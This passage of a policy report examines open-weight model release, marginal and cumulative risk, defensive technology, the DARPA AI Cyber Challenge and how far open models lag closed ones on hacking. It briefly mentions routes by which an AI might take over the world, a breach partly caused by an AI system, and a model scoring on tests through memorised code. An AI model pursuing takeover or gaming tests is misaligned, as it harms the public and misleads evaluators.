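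The premise about institutions is plausible, especially for large attacks. A country with few electrical engineers will take longer to restore its grid, and one with poor sanitation and few hospitals will cope worse with an epidemic. A new government may have no contacts at the company whose model is being used to produce propaganda against it. Adaptation also requires money and technical skill, which take time to acquire.

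The date, however, is a judgement. Bengio and colleagues report little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI harms anywhere, and they expect the right measures to vary with geography, language and income. Gandhi and colleagues couldn't say whether even Australia was resilient enough. With so little evidence, nobody can show how far most developing countries will fall short in 2030. "Developing countries" is also too broad a category, since India is much better placed to adapt than the Democratic Republic of Congo.

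Some defences are also easy to copy or buy. Airports around the world adopted similar security checks after the attacks of September 2001, and a software patch works in any country where people install it. A company that screens its orders for synthetic DNA protects people far from its laboratory. But a country can't simply copy or buy a competent health ministry, so this reply is weakest for the attacks that would do the most damage.

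Exposure also varies between countries. The example assumed 40 attacks in each country, but criminals have fewer targets where few people bank online. That protection shrinks as a country goes digital, and keeping it may mean a large economic loss. If AI-assisted thieves repeatedly rob a region's first digital bank, people may go back to cash. The main loss is then a banking system that never develops, which a count of attacks would not include.

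Withholding the weights also has drawbacks for these countries. Tse and colleagues point out that local developers can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect and run them where the internet is unreliable. A rule that protects a poor country from a model may also deprive that country of tools it would use to develop or defend itself.

The conclusion doesn't require the claim about 2030, only that some countries have weaker defences than the one where the developer measured resilience, which is hardly in doubt. A developer therefore can't justify an open release by pointing to the defences at home. Whether it should withhold the model is a separate question, since the weaker country's defences could be strengthened instead. In the example, raising the second country's capacity from 15 attacks to 40 would cut its losses from $265 million to $40 million a year, and the release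 would then satisfy both rules. It would be worth spending up to $225 million a year on this.

### When resilience falls after a release

Tse and colleagues compare exposure with resilience at the time of release, but the weights remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Suppose the first country can handle 60 attacks when the developer publishes the model. Three years later, after budget cuts and a long epidemic, it can handle only 30, so the same 40 attacks are now too many even though the model hasn't changed.

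The developer of a closed model could respond by tightening its filters or withdrawing the model. Tse and colleagues say that an open-weight model can move into the red zone after release, and that the response must then come from the wider ecosystem, such as the websites that host copies. Bengio and colleagues note that determined people can still find a model elsewhere after websites remove it, and that a developer who publishes a corrected version can't make anyone adopt it.

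A regulator should therefore compare the 40 attacks with the lowest capacity it reasonably expects during the model's useful life, not with this year's capacity. If a fall to 30 is a serious possibility, the model fails the test. Exposure may also rise as people find better ways to use the same weights.

Releasing a model's weights may also increase resilience, because defenders can use them to improve their own tools. Attackers also move on to newer models, so an old one matters less each year. In some cases these effects will outweigh the danger. But releasing too early is harder to correct than waiting too long, because a developer who has waited can still publish the weights next year but can't recall them once they are public.

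### When small increases add up

Suppose that the first country can handle 60 attacks, that existing models already cause 40, and that its regulator approves any release that adds no more than five. If the next five releases each add five attacks, the regulator will approve them all, and the total will reach 65, which is more than the country can handle. Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn of this kind of accumulation.

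The problem comes from the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If there were 20 attacks a year before modern AI, the fifth release brings the increase to 45 measured against the first baseline, but adds only five measured against the second. The paper finds that developers use the two baselines inconsistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline keeps shifting. For open weights, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each release against the previous one a "slippery slope".

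Even with a fixed baseline, an increase in risk can look very different in absolute and relative terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A forum post called *marginal risk is bs* goes further and objects to the concept itself, because institutions use it to justify unacceptable risks. A reply in the comments starts from three developers with independent risks of 80 per cent. If these are risks of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one developer causes it is 99.2 per cent. If one of them stops work, the chance falls to 96 per cent. Each developer can truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, but if all three stopped, the whole 99.2 per cent would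 disappear. Marginal risk is still useful to a developer deciding alone, who needs to know what its own choice would change, but the example shows that three such decisions can't replace a joint one.

Companies have written this reasoning into their policies. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could make this judgement reliably, because it knows little about its competitors' models. They also find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a rival has killed more passengers.

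For misuse, they say the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, total risk probably rises with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

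The same conditions determine when simple addition is wrong. If attackers already have a free model that meets all their needs, a second one that does the same things may cause no extra attacks. The regulator in the example should therefore estimate how many attacks would occur with all available models, including the new one, and compare that total with 60.

Tse and colleagues' threshold would prevent the slow build-up if assessors used it this way, but as written it concerns the exposure that "a given open-weight release" generates. If a country can handle 60 separate attacks, five releases that each caused 15 would each pass, but together they would cause 75. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold.

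A limit on total attacks raises the problem of how to divide the remaining capacity among developers. If 40 attacks already occur and the limit is 60, a regulator could favour whichever developer applies first, or whichever model brings the largest benefits per additional attack. The first method encourages developers to rush, and the second requires estimates that hardly anyone can make. If the developers are in different countries, there may be no regulator with the authority to choose between them.

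## Defensive technology and infrastructure

A country that can handle only 60 serious attacks a year can either limit which models developers release or learn to handle more attacks. People who favour the second option see safety largely as something to build in the world, through cleaner indoor air, software with fewer flaws and laboratories that check their customers' orders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave this view its best-known name, defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

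### Which technologies count as defensive

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, and points out that the last century's gains in life expectancy far exceed the losses from its wars. But he argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking companies won't find the right direction by themselves. He thinks society should speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help people attack one another. Writers in the effective altruist movement had already proposed this as "differential technology development". Buterin calls his version d/acc, where the "d" can stand for "differential", defence, decentralisation or democracy.

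He sorts defensive technology into four domains.

| Domain | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Satellite internet, which kept Ukraine online during the war; ways to live without long supply chains |
| Biology | Air filters, monitoring of wastewater, cheap rapid tests, vaccines that local laboratories can make |
| Computer security | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs from the rest of the computer, replacements for passwords |
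| Information | Crowdsourced fact-checking; prediction markets, where people bet on future events |

People can agree on who the attacker is more easily in computer security than when the threat is false information. Almost everyone agrees that a person who hacks into an account and empties it is a thief, but people disagree about who is spreading falsehoods in an election.

Most of the list would be worth having even if AI did not exist. In *d/acc*, his January 2025 restatement, Buterin connects the list to AI by asking how an AI system could take over the world. It might hack our computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, and each route has a matching defence. The list offers less protection if companies and ministries voluntarily hand over their decisions because AI is cheaper than managers, which a firewall doesn't prevent.

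### Why Buterin prefers decentralised defences

Buterin wants defences that people can use without relying on a central authority, for two main reasons. First, people have less need of a powerful protector where defence is easy. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive among stronger neighbours despite its weak central government. He expects easy attack to lead to fighting, followed by rule by the strongest. Second, the authority may itself be the source of the danger, or may simply be wrong. An air filter protects a household even if the health ministry doesn't believe a disease is airborne. *d/acc* gives the example of the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

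The Swiss case is weak evidence, and Buterin himself gives part of the credit to good political strategy. Mountains also protect whoever holds them, including a local tyrant. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) observes that few people are able to modify open-source software, even though everyone is allowed to, so most people still depend on those who make their tools. Buterin also cited polls in which his Twitter followers preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any single group monopolise it. Nielsen replies that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are unusually likely to distrust central control.

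Some defences also depend on central coordination. Laboratories can't screen orders for dangerous DNA unless somebody maintains a list of what is dangerous. In the earlier example of telephone fraud, 25 regions noticed the increase in fraud only after combining their figures.

### Telling defence from offence

In 2023 Buterin defined an offensive technology as one that makes it easier to act against other people's interests. His more practical test for builders, from 2025, is that a tool should work better for building and protecting than for destroying, and should keep people safe even if the people or AI systems in charge are not good. An air filter passes both parts because it is hard to hurt anyone with one and it works no matter who owns it. A missile fails the second part because it defends a country only if the right side has it.

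Nielsen expects it to be very difficult to separate defensive technologies from offensive ones, because most can be used both ways. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and a government can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, but admits that this is tricky too. Buterin accepts that defence has no clear boundary, but compares it to freedom, which remains a useful idea although people argue about what it covers.

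That reply works well for technologies that clearly favor defense, such as air filters, or offense, such as nuclear weapons. Many of the AI tools that matter most for security fall between the two, and their effect depends less on the tool than on what attackers and defenders can each do with it.

### One tool for both sides

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, at a given cost to each. For example, a program that searches other software for flaws is useful both to that software's maintainers and to criminals.

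Finding a software flaw before attackers do isn't enough, because a fix protects only the computers that have installed it. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't yet installed the fix.

Suppose 10,000 clinics use the same records software, and each day after a fix comes out, 10 per cent of the clinics still exposed install it. We can measure the danger in clinic-days. A clinic-day is one clinic open to a working attack for one day.

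If attackers find the flaw first and maintainers need 30 days to write a fix, all the clinics are exposed for those 30 days, a total of 300,000 clinic-days. Slow installation of the fix adds another 100,000. If maintainers find the flaw first and attackers need ten days to work out an attack from the published fix, the exposure is only about 35,000 clinic-days, because most clinics have installed the fix by then.

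If both sides have an AI tool that cuts the 30 days and the ten days to one day each, exposure falls from 400,000 clinic-days to 110,000 when attackers find the flaw first. When maintainers find it first, exposure rises from 35,000 to 90,000, because attackers now reach nearly every clinic before it installs the fix. The average over many flaws depends on who usually finds them first and on how quickly clinics install fixes.

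| Flaws that attackers find first | Exposed clinics that install the fix each day | Clinic-days per flaw without the tool | Clinic-days per flaw with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 217,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 71,000 | 92,000 |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 32,000 | 12,000 |

In the second row, the tool makes the clinics less safe, even though both sides have equal access to it and maintainers find nine out of ten flaws. In the third row, the same tool makes the clinics safer because they install fixes faster. Early access for defenders would help in the same way, provided they used the time to install fixes as well as write them.

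The figures are invented and the model is crude. A real tool would also change how many flaws people find and who finds them first. If maintainers fixed old flaws faster than programmers wrote new ones, attackers would have fewer and fewer to find. Installing fixes immediately is also risky, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best available test of such tools is a two-year American competition to build systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the competition's design, drawing on the organisers' database, the competitors' code and discussions with those involved. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, part of the winning team, so they are not wholly independent.

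Forty-two teams entered the competition and seven reached the final in August 2025. The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, the largest of which had 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, mostly new ones modelled on old ones, so that a language model couldn't just reproduce answers from its training data. Eight of the 48 scored projects contained no planted flaws and were included only so that the systems could look for unknown ones. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from every team, which made it harder to score with a patch that blocked only one form of an attack.

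According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The totals combine the work of all seven teams, so an organisation that runs just one system should expect to find fewer flaws.

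The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java. These are stronger evidence of usefulness than the planted flaws because nobody chose them to suit the test. The teams supplied patches for 11 of them, all in Java, according to *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides that announced the results. DARPA reports similar success in both languages on the planted flaws. Six flaws are too few to show that the systems can't repair C programs, but the difference is a reason not to assume that results on planted flaws will hold for real ones.

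Running the seven systems cost $359,000 in computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted and real. DARPA instead gives an average of about $152 per task, which it compares with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. In the slides, the $152 is the cost of one successful submission, which could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's report or a bundle of related findings. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. The $5,000 is still cheap for a serious flaw, but it is more than 30 times DARPA's figure, and it leaves out two years of development.

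In terms of the clinic example, the competition tested only how quickly someone can write a fix. A patch that takes 45 minutes to write may still wait weeks for a volunteer to review it and longer for a hospital to schedule the update. The organisers also supplied ready-made entry points for testing the programs and did not score the five projects that lacked them, so a company whose software has none would need some preparation. DARPA has added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that get their systems into use in important software.

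DARPA is making all seven systems open source so that defenders can use them immediately. Attackers can use them too, and would want the half of each system that produces inputs that trigger flaws. Turning an input that crashes a program into a working break-in usually takes much more work, but the input shows attackers where to start. Whether the release helps defenders on balance depends on the same quantities as the table of clinics, and the competition didn't measure those quantities.

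### Giving people a reason to install fixes

A clinic that delays a software update saves staff time, but part of the cost falls on others. Suppose that updating costs the clinic $500, and that delaying exposes it to an expected loss of $300 from an attack. Criminals would also use its computers to attack its neighbours, who face an expected loss of $2,000. The clinic will delay, although updating would leave it and its neighbours $1,800 better off in total.

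Buterin suggests making owners liable if an AI system takes over their equipment during a catastrophe. If the clinic had to pay for its neighbours' losses, it would face an expected bill of $2,300 for delaying and would update. Liability would give owners a reason to install defences without a regulator having to decide which ones. However, a small clinic may have neither the staff to update quickly nor the money to pay damages, and if it went bankrupt, its neighbours would not be compensated. Buterin also warns against imposing liability everywhere, since the fear of lawsuits can keep small organisations from trying anything new.

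Buterin proposed this in reply to the criticism of his first essay that he found most convincing. Critics argued that if powerful AI is only a few years away, there won't be time to build all these defences, and society will also have to slow the dangerous technology. He largely accepts this. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. He regards both measures as temporary ways to gain time for building defences. Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive technology, therefore does not present it as a reason to rule out restrictions.

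### Screening DNA orders

Biology laboratories can order custom synthetic DNA from companies. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants these companies to use AI models that check every order against a database of fragments from dangerous organisms and stop production if they find a match or a suspicious combination. He calls this and similar uses "defensive AI" and proposes it as a third pillar of American policy, alongside restrictions on chip exports and safeguards on models. He also cites banks, which already use models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds.

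Nouri argues for screening but does not test it. A researcher can test screening software by giving it dangerous and harmless sequences and counting its mistakes, but the results are easy to misread because protection also requires companies to run the software and staff to act on its warnings. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of dangerous orders and staff stop 90 per cent of those it flags. A company that screens then stops 85.5 per cent of dangerous orders. If 80 per cent of companies screen and a buyer picks a company at random, the chance of stopping a dangerous order falls to about 68 per cent. It falls to zero if the buyer knows which companies don't screen and orders from one of them.

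Better screening software would barely help against a buyer who can order from a company that doesn't screen. Legal duties to screen would help if enough countries adopted them, but Australia, for example, had none when Gandhi and colleagues examined it. Good results from a laboratory test of the software should therefore do little to reassure a country whose researchers can buy from companies that don't use it.

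### Clean air and the size of an epidemic

Screening also depends on knowing what to look for, while an air filter removes particles whatever virus they carry. Buterin imagines an epidemic in 2042 that fades within two months. In his scenario, buildings already have good filters, and about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when an air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive.

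The scenario is fictional, but its arithmetic is sound. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if they infect fewer than one. Suppose the average is 2.5 with no defence, filters cut it by 40 per cent to 1.5, and masks and staying at home cut it by another 40 per cent to 0.9. If the epidemic starts with 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 950,000 new cases with no defence, 5,800 with filters alone and 35 with all three measures.

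Every phishing theft that the defences miss still happens, but far from perfect defences can end an outbreak of infectious disease if together they bring the average number of people each case infects below one. If they fall just short of that, they only slow the outbreak. This is a strong case for combining several cheap measures, but the 40 per cent figures are invented, and what filters achieve in ordinary schools and offices needs to be measured before anyone plans around them.

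### AI-generated media

DARPA's organisers could check a patch by running the input that used to crash the program, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a recording is genuine. Nouri proposes training models on verified archives and on the habits of fake accounts to flag fakes before many people see them, but he acknowledges that current detection tools are not keeping up.

Test results for deepfake detectors also go out of date quickly. A software flaw, once fixed, normally stays fixed in that version of the program, but a detector that recognises this year's synthetic voices may miss next year's. A score on old fakes is therefore weak evidence of protection now. Cameras that sign their images avoid this problem, but they protect people only if enough genuine recordings are signed and people check the signatures.

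Buterin puts more hope in Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to other people's posts. Its algorithm publishes the notes that win approval across the political spectrum, rather than those with the most votes. A note approved by 30 people from each of two opposed camps is more likely to appear than one approved by 900 people from a single camp. This prevents a faction from publishing its own version through numbers alone, and no central authority decides what is true.

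The same rule limits what the notes can do. They require agreement between people who usually disagree, which is least likely on the most bitterly disputed claims. Agreement also takes time, and a fake recording released on the eve of an election may have reached most of its audience before a note appears. As with the clinics' patches, a correct note protects only the people it reaches in time. A useful test would therefore count how many people saw the fake without the note, as well as how often published notes are accurate.

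The evidence is strongest for software, where there has been a large trial with known answers, but even there it covers only some of the steps needed for protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) similarly finds that current efforts to build societal resilience as a whole are uneven and largely untested.

### Agreeing in advance what to do

Defences will sometimes fail, and people then have to act together, often without knowing one another's plans. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Mengesha proposes a way to prepare for this. The leading developers publish policies on when they will test, restrict or withhold a model, but Mengesha finds that these policies focus on prevention and include little about coordinating with others once prevention fails.

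Prevention that works 99 per cent of the time still has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 independent cases. Mengesha still considers prevention the most valuable investment against existential risk, but argues that additional effort would do more good if spent on preparing for failures. This is a careful form of the priority claim, because it applies only to additional effort and does not require cuts to spending on models.

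Under a proposed Scenario Response Registry, a public authority would keep a library of possible crises, such as a hacking campaign that also disables safety systems in biological laboratories. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and overlaps. If ten banks named the same backup AI provider, for example, the authority could notice before an outage that the provider couldn't serve them all.

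Companies might file impressive plans and ignore them. Mengesha therefore suggests that they put up a bond, which they would lose if a trigger they had chosen occurred and they failed to act. But someone would have to establish that the trigger had occurred, often from evidence the company controls. A company could also protect its bond by choosing a trigger that is unlikely to occur. Mengesha also proposes scoring the plans for quality, which would help more with preventing weak triggers than with establishing whether a trigger had occurred. AI harms are also harder to classify than nuclear accidents, for which an international agency already provides a standard scale.

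Mengesha supports the idea of a registry with experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When players don't know how much they need to contribute, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed. A registry would show companies what others intend to do but not how close the danger is, so the experiments support it only indirectly. Mengesha calls the proposal tentative, and it would be sensible to try it first with a single industry and a few scenarios.

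### Who pays for defence

Mengesha also explains why companies won't build enough of this capacity on their own. Whoever slows down or keeps spare capacity bears the costs, while the benefits spread across society. A firm may also prefer to keep its plans vague so that it has more room to negotiate with regulators and rivals.

Nielsen makes the same complaint about d/acc. Markets tend to undersupply public goods such as safety, and Buterin's first essay didn't explain how to make safety profitable. Nielsen's example is the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much, presumably because other companies would then prepare for the next epidemic.

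In his restatement, Buterin describes several schemes for funding public goods without a central planner. He acknowledges that some become popularity contests, in which well-known applications win money and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. This is a serious problem for security because a flaw in an obscure component can expose every program that uses it. Governments can fund such work, as DARPA did, and so can philanthropists. The largest recent pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls OpenAI and therefore has an interest in how people judge the safety of AI.

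### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, sets out the Foundation's plans. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes resilience as the "ecosystem approach" needed to reduce AI's risks so that society can get the most from its benefits. The programme begins with four areas:

1. Biology: making it harder to obtain the means for a biological attack, detecting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment, indoor air and medicines. The Foundation gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen.
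2. Computer security: protecting critical systems, especially those of organisations that can't afford the defences large companies buy.
3. AI model safety: independent evaluation, ways to verify that models are safe in use, and research on making them behave as people intend.
4. Young people: independent research on how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would announce them soon, but did not name the recipients or say how the money would be divided among the four areas. The Foundation expected to spend over $1 billion across several programmes in the following year, and eventually a combined $25 billion on resilience and medical research. Effects on jobs are part of the same agenda but have their own programme.

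Focusing on less wealthy organisations makes sense because they can struggle to install fixes. A large bank can usually install one within days, while a small water company may have nobody responsible for doing so. Defences that work against any pathogen don't depend on somebody having listed the right one in advance.

In its third area, the Foundation treats model safety as one part of resilience, whereas most researchers treat it as the main subject and societal measures as an addition. Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on technical alignment, and says the Foundation now sees alignment as "only one part of the puzzle", though still a critical one.

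Zaremba's comparison with electricity gives the reversal some support. People made electricity safe with insulated wires and circuit breakers as well as testing bodies and wiring codes. Insulation is a property of the product, and it would be odd to leave it out of an account of how electricity became safe. Similarly, a model that refuses to help a criminal belongs in an account of how a society resists crime.

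### Whether so wide a definition still distinguishes anything

The Foundation's definition covers air filters, alignment research, hospital computers and studies of teenagers. It seems to include almost any work to reduce harm from AI, and could even include restricting a model's release, since that also reduces risk. Buterin's definition has blurred boundaries, but it does exclude some technologies. For example, it excludes a surveillance system that works only if its owners are benevolent, however many crimes the system prevents.

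A broad definition can still be useful to a funder. Someone with $10 million to spend on preventing epidemics should weigh better air filters against better model safeguards, but a budget restricted to "model safety" would exclude the filters. The broad term describes the common goal, and the four areas distinguish the methods.

Defining resilience to include model safety becomes misleading when people use total resilience spending as evidence of what funders prioritize. Suppose two foundations each spend $100 million on resilience. One puts $90 million into alignment and $10 million into air filters, and the other does the opposite. Their priorities are opposite, but both can report the same total. The wide definition also makes it hard to state the claim that resilience matters more than model safety, because the claim means almost nothing if resilience includes model safety.

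The narrower term "societal adaptation" avoids this problem by covering only changes outside the model. The Foundation could keep its own terms and still publish what it spends on each area. Until it does, nobody can tell from the $130 million total whether money is moving towards or away from work on models.

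## Adaptation buffers: the time between first appearance and wide availability

Defences take time to build, and those finished after attacks begin come too late for the first victims. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available to build defences an adaptation buffer. It starts when a capability first appears in leading models and ends when the capability becomes widely available.

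### Toner's argument

Toner accepts four premises that often lead people to a different conclusion:

1. AI is improving quickly, including at programming and scientific research.
2. It could eventually make massive attacks much easier, such as hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new biological weapon.
3. Enough people want to carry out such attacks that some will try.
4. Nobody can reliably stop them yet, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people.

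Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation, a policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to most actors. They would track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and add safeguards to the models themselves. Toner thinks each measure may have a place, but that permanent control is the wrong goal.

Her reason is that policies can have two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever models are most advanced at the time, and building them takes ever larger data centres. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. That ability may be very expensive to create at first, but the cost then falls quickly. If it fell by 90% every two years, as Mosaic claimed for GPT-3's performance, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $1 million four years later.

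A permanent restriction would therefore have to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

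Some supporters of open models end their argument there, but Toner points out that the attacks would still be possible. She wants governments and companies to use the buffer to prepare. They could help infrastructure operators rework their security, build the latest models' abilities into common security software, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She presents these ideas as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

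Toner also suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for a while, and researchers can forecast a dangerous capability before it arrives. She therefore supports some restriction, provided that it is limited and gives society time to adapt.

The uranium comparison makes the spread of AI seem more automatic than it is today. For the strongest capabilities, the buffer often ends because one of a few companies publishes a model's weights, long before a hobbyist could train an equivalent model. Persuading those companies to wait is much easier than monitoring every computer owner, which supports the temporary delays that Toner accepts. Falling costs would still undermine a permanent ban.

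### The limits she states

Toner doesn't claim the strategy will work. She is pessimistic if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil. Even with a single threat, there could be too little time to adapt, or adapting could require changes that infrastructure operators can't make.

A new technique could also suddenly improve models that people have already downloaded. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, shows how this could happen. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its results on tests of exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a group with enough skill and computing power could in principle have made similar gains without waiting for Z.ai.

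The argument doesn't apply to frontier targets either. Export controls may limit who can build a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, even though they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

Finally, Toner excludes loss of control. Societies have long dealt with technologies that give criminals more powerful tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people. There may also be no buffer when the AI system itself causes the harm. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, for example, the harm came before outsiders had any access to the model mainly responsible.

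### What has to happen before the buffer ends

A buffer is long enough if:

time to notice the capability + time to develop a defence + time to deploy it widely < length of the buffer

Suppose that a closed model becomes able to break into hospital systems, and that open models match it six months later. Researchers need one month to notice, programmers need another to write the fixes, and hospitals take six more to install them. The defence is complete after eight months, two months too late. If researchers had forecast the capability two months before it appeared, the defence would have been complete five months after it appeared, one month before open models matched it. The defence would also have been complete in time if hospitals had installed the fixes in under four months.

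A late defence can still partly succeed. If 90 per cent of hospitals install the fixes in time, criminals have far fewer targets. But screening by 90 per cent of DNA companies would do little to stop a determined buyer. The condition is therefore strictest for attacks that need only one gap and do enormous damage.

### How long the buffer lasts

Most estimates measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Researchers take an open model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and count the months between the two releases. Using this method on a general index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. A short lag therefore means that existing abilities spread quickly, but open models may still be well behind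 the newest closed ones.

*Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes several estimates of the general lag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One test consisted of 70 short tasks. Another was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

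GLM-5.3 is newer, and estimates for it differ. Barry placed it on Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anthropic tested it directly against Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that appeared in April 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

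| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, hacking benchmarks, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
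| Anthropic's test, as reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Under 5 months |

AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months for both models it tested, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This range understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse in the simulated attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best of its time. Epoch's later estimate of six to seven months comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. Anthropic's result covers a single benchmark, and the company competes with Z.ai and has criticised the release.

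About half a year seems a reasonable estimate for hacking, but it could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of GLM-5.3's apparent ability may also come from memory. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful searches for flaws that Irregular examined, though the company had seen the same thing in closed models. On the other hand, the gap may be shorter than estimated because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, as an attacker might.

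Differences in scores don't measure lengths of time. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on another Chinese model. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. That gap is large, but defenders also need to know how quickly open models are closing it.

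The length of the buffer also depends on what "wide availability" means. A criminal group that can afford suitable computers gets the capability on the day a company publishes the weights. Someone with only a home computer has to wait for a smaller model, which Epoch AI found in August 2025 took up to a year. None of the hacking figures measures the buffer for biology, where some of the defences Toner wants take longest to build.

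### What a lag means for the length of tasks

The lag can also be expressed through the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. If this length doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is *m* months behind can handle tasks 2^(−*m*/4.7) times as long as the best model can. This is about 55 per cent for a lag of four months and 36 per cent for seven months. If the best closed model can complete ten-hour tasks, open models with these lags can complete tasks of about 5.5 and 3.6 hours.

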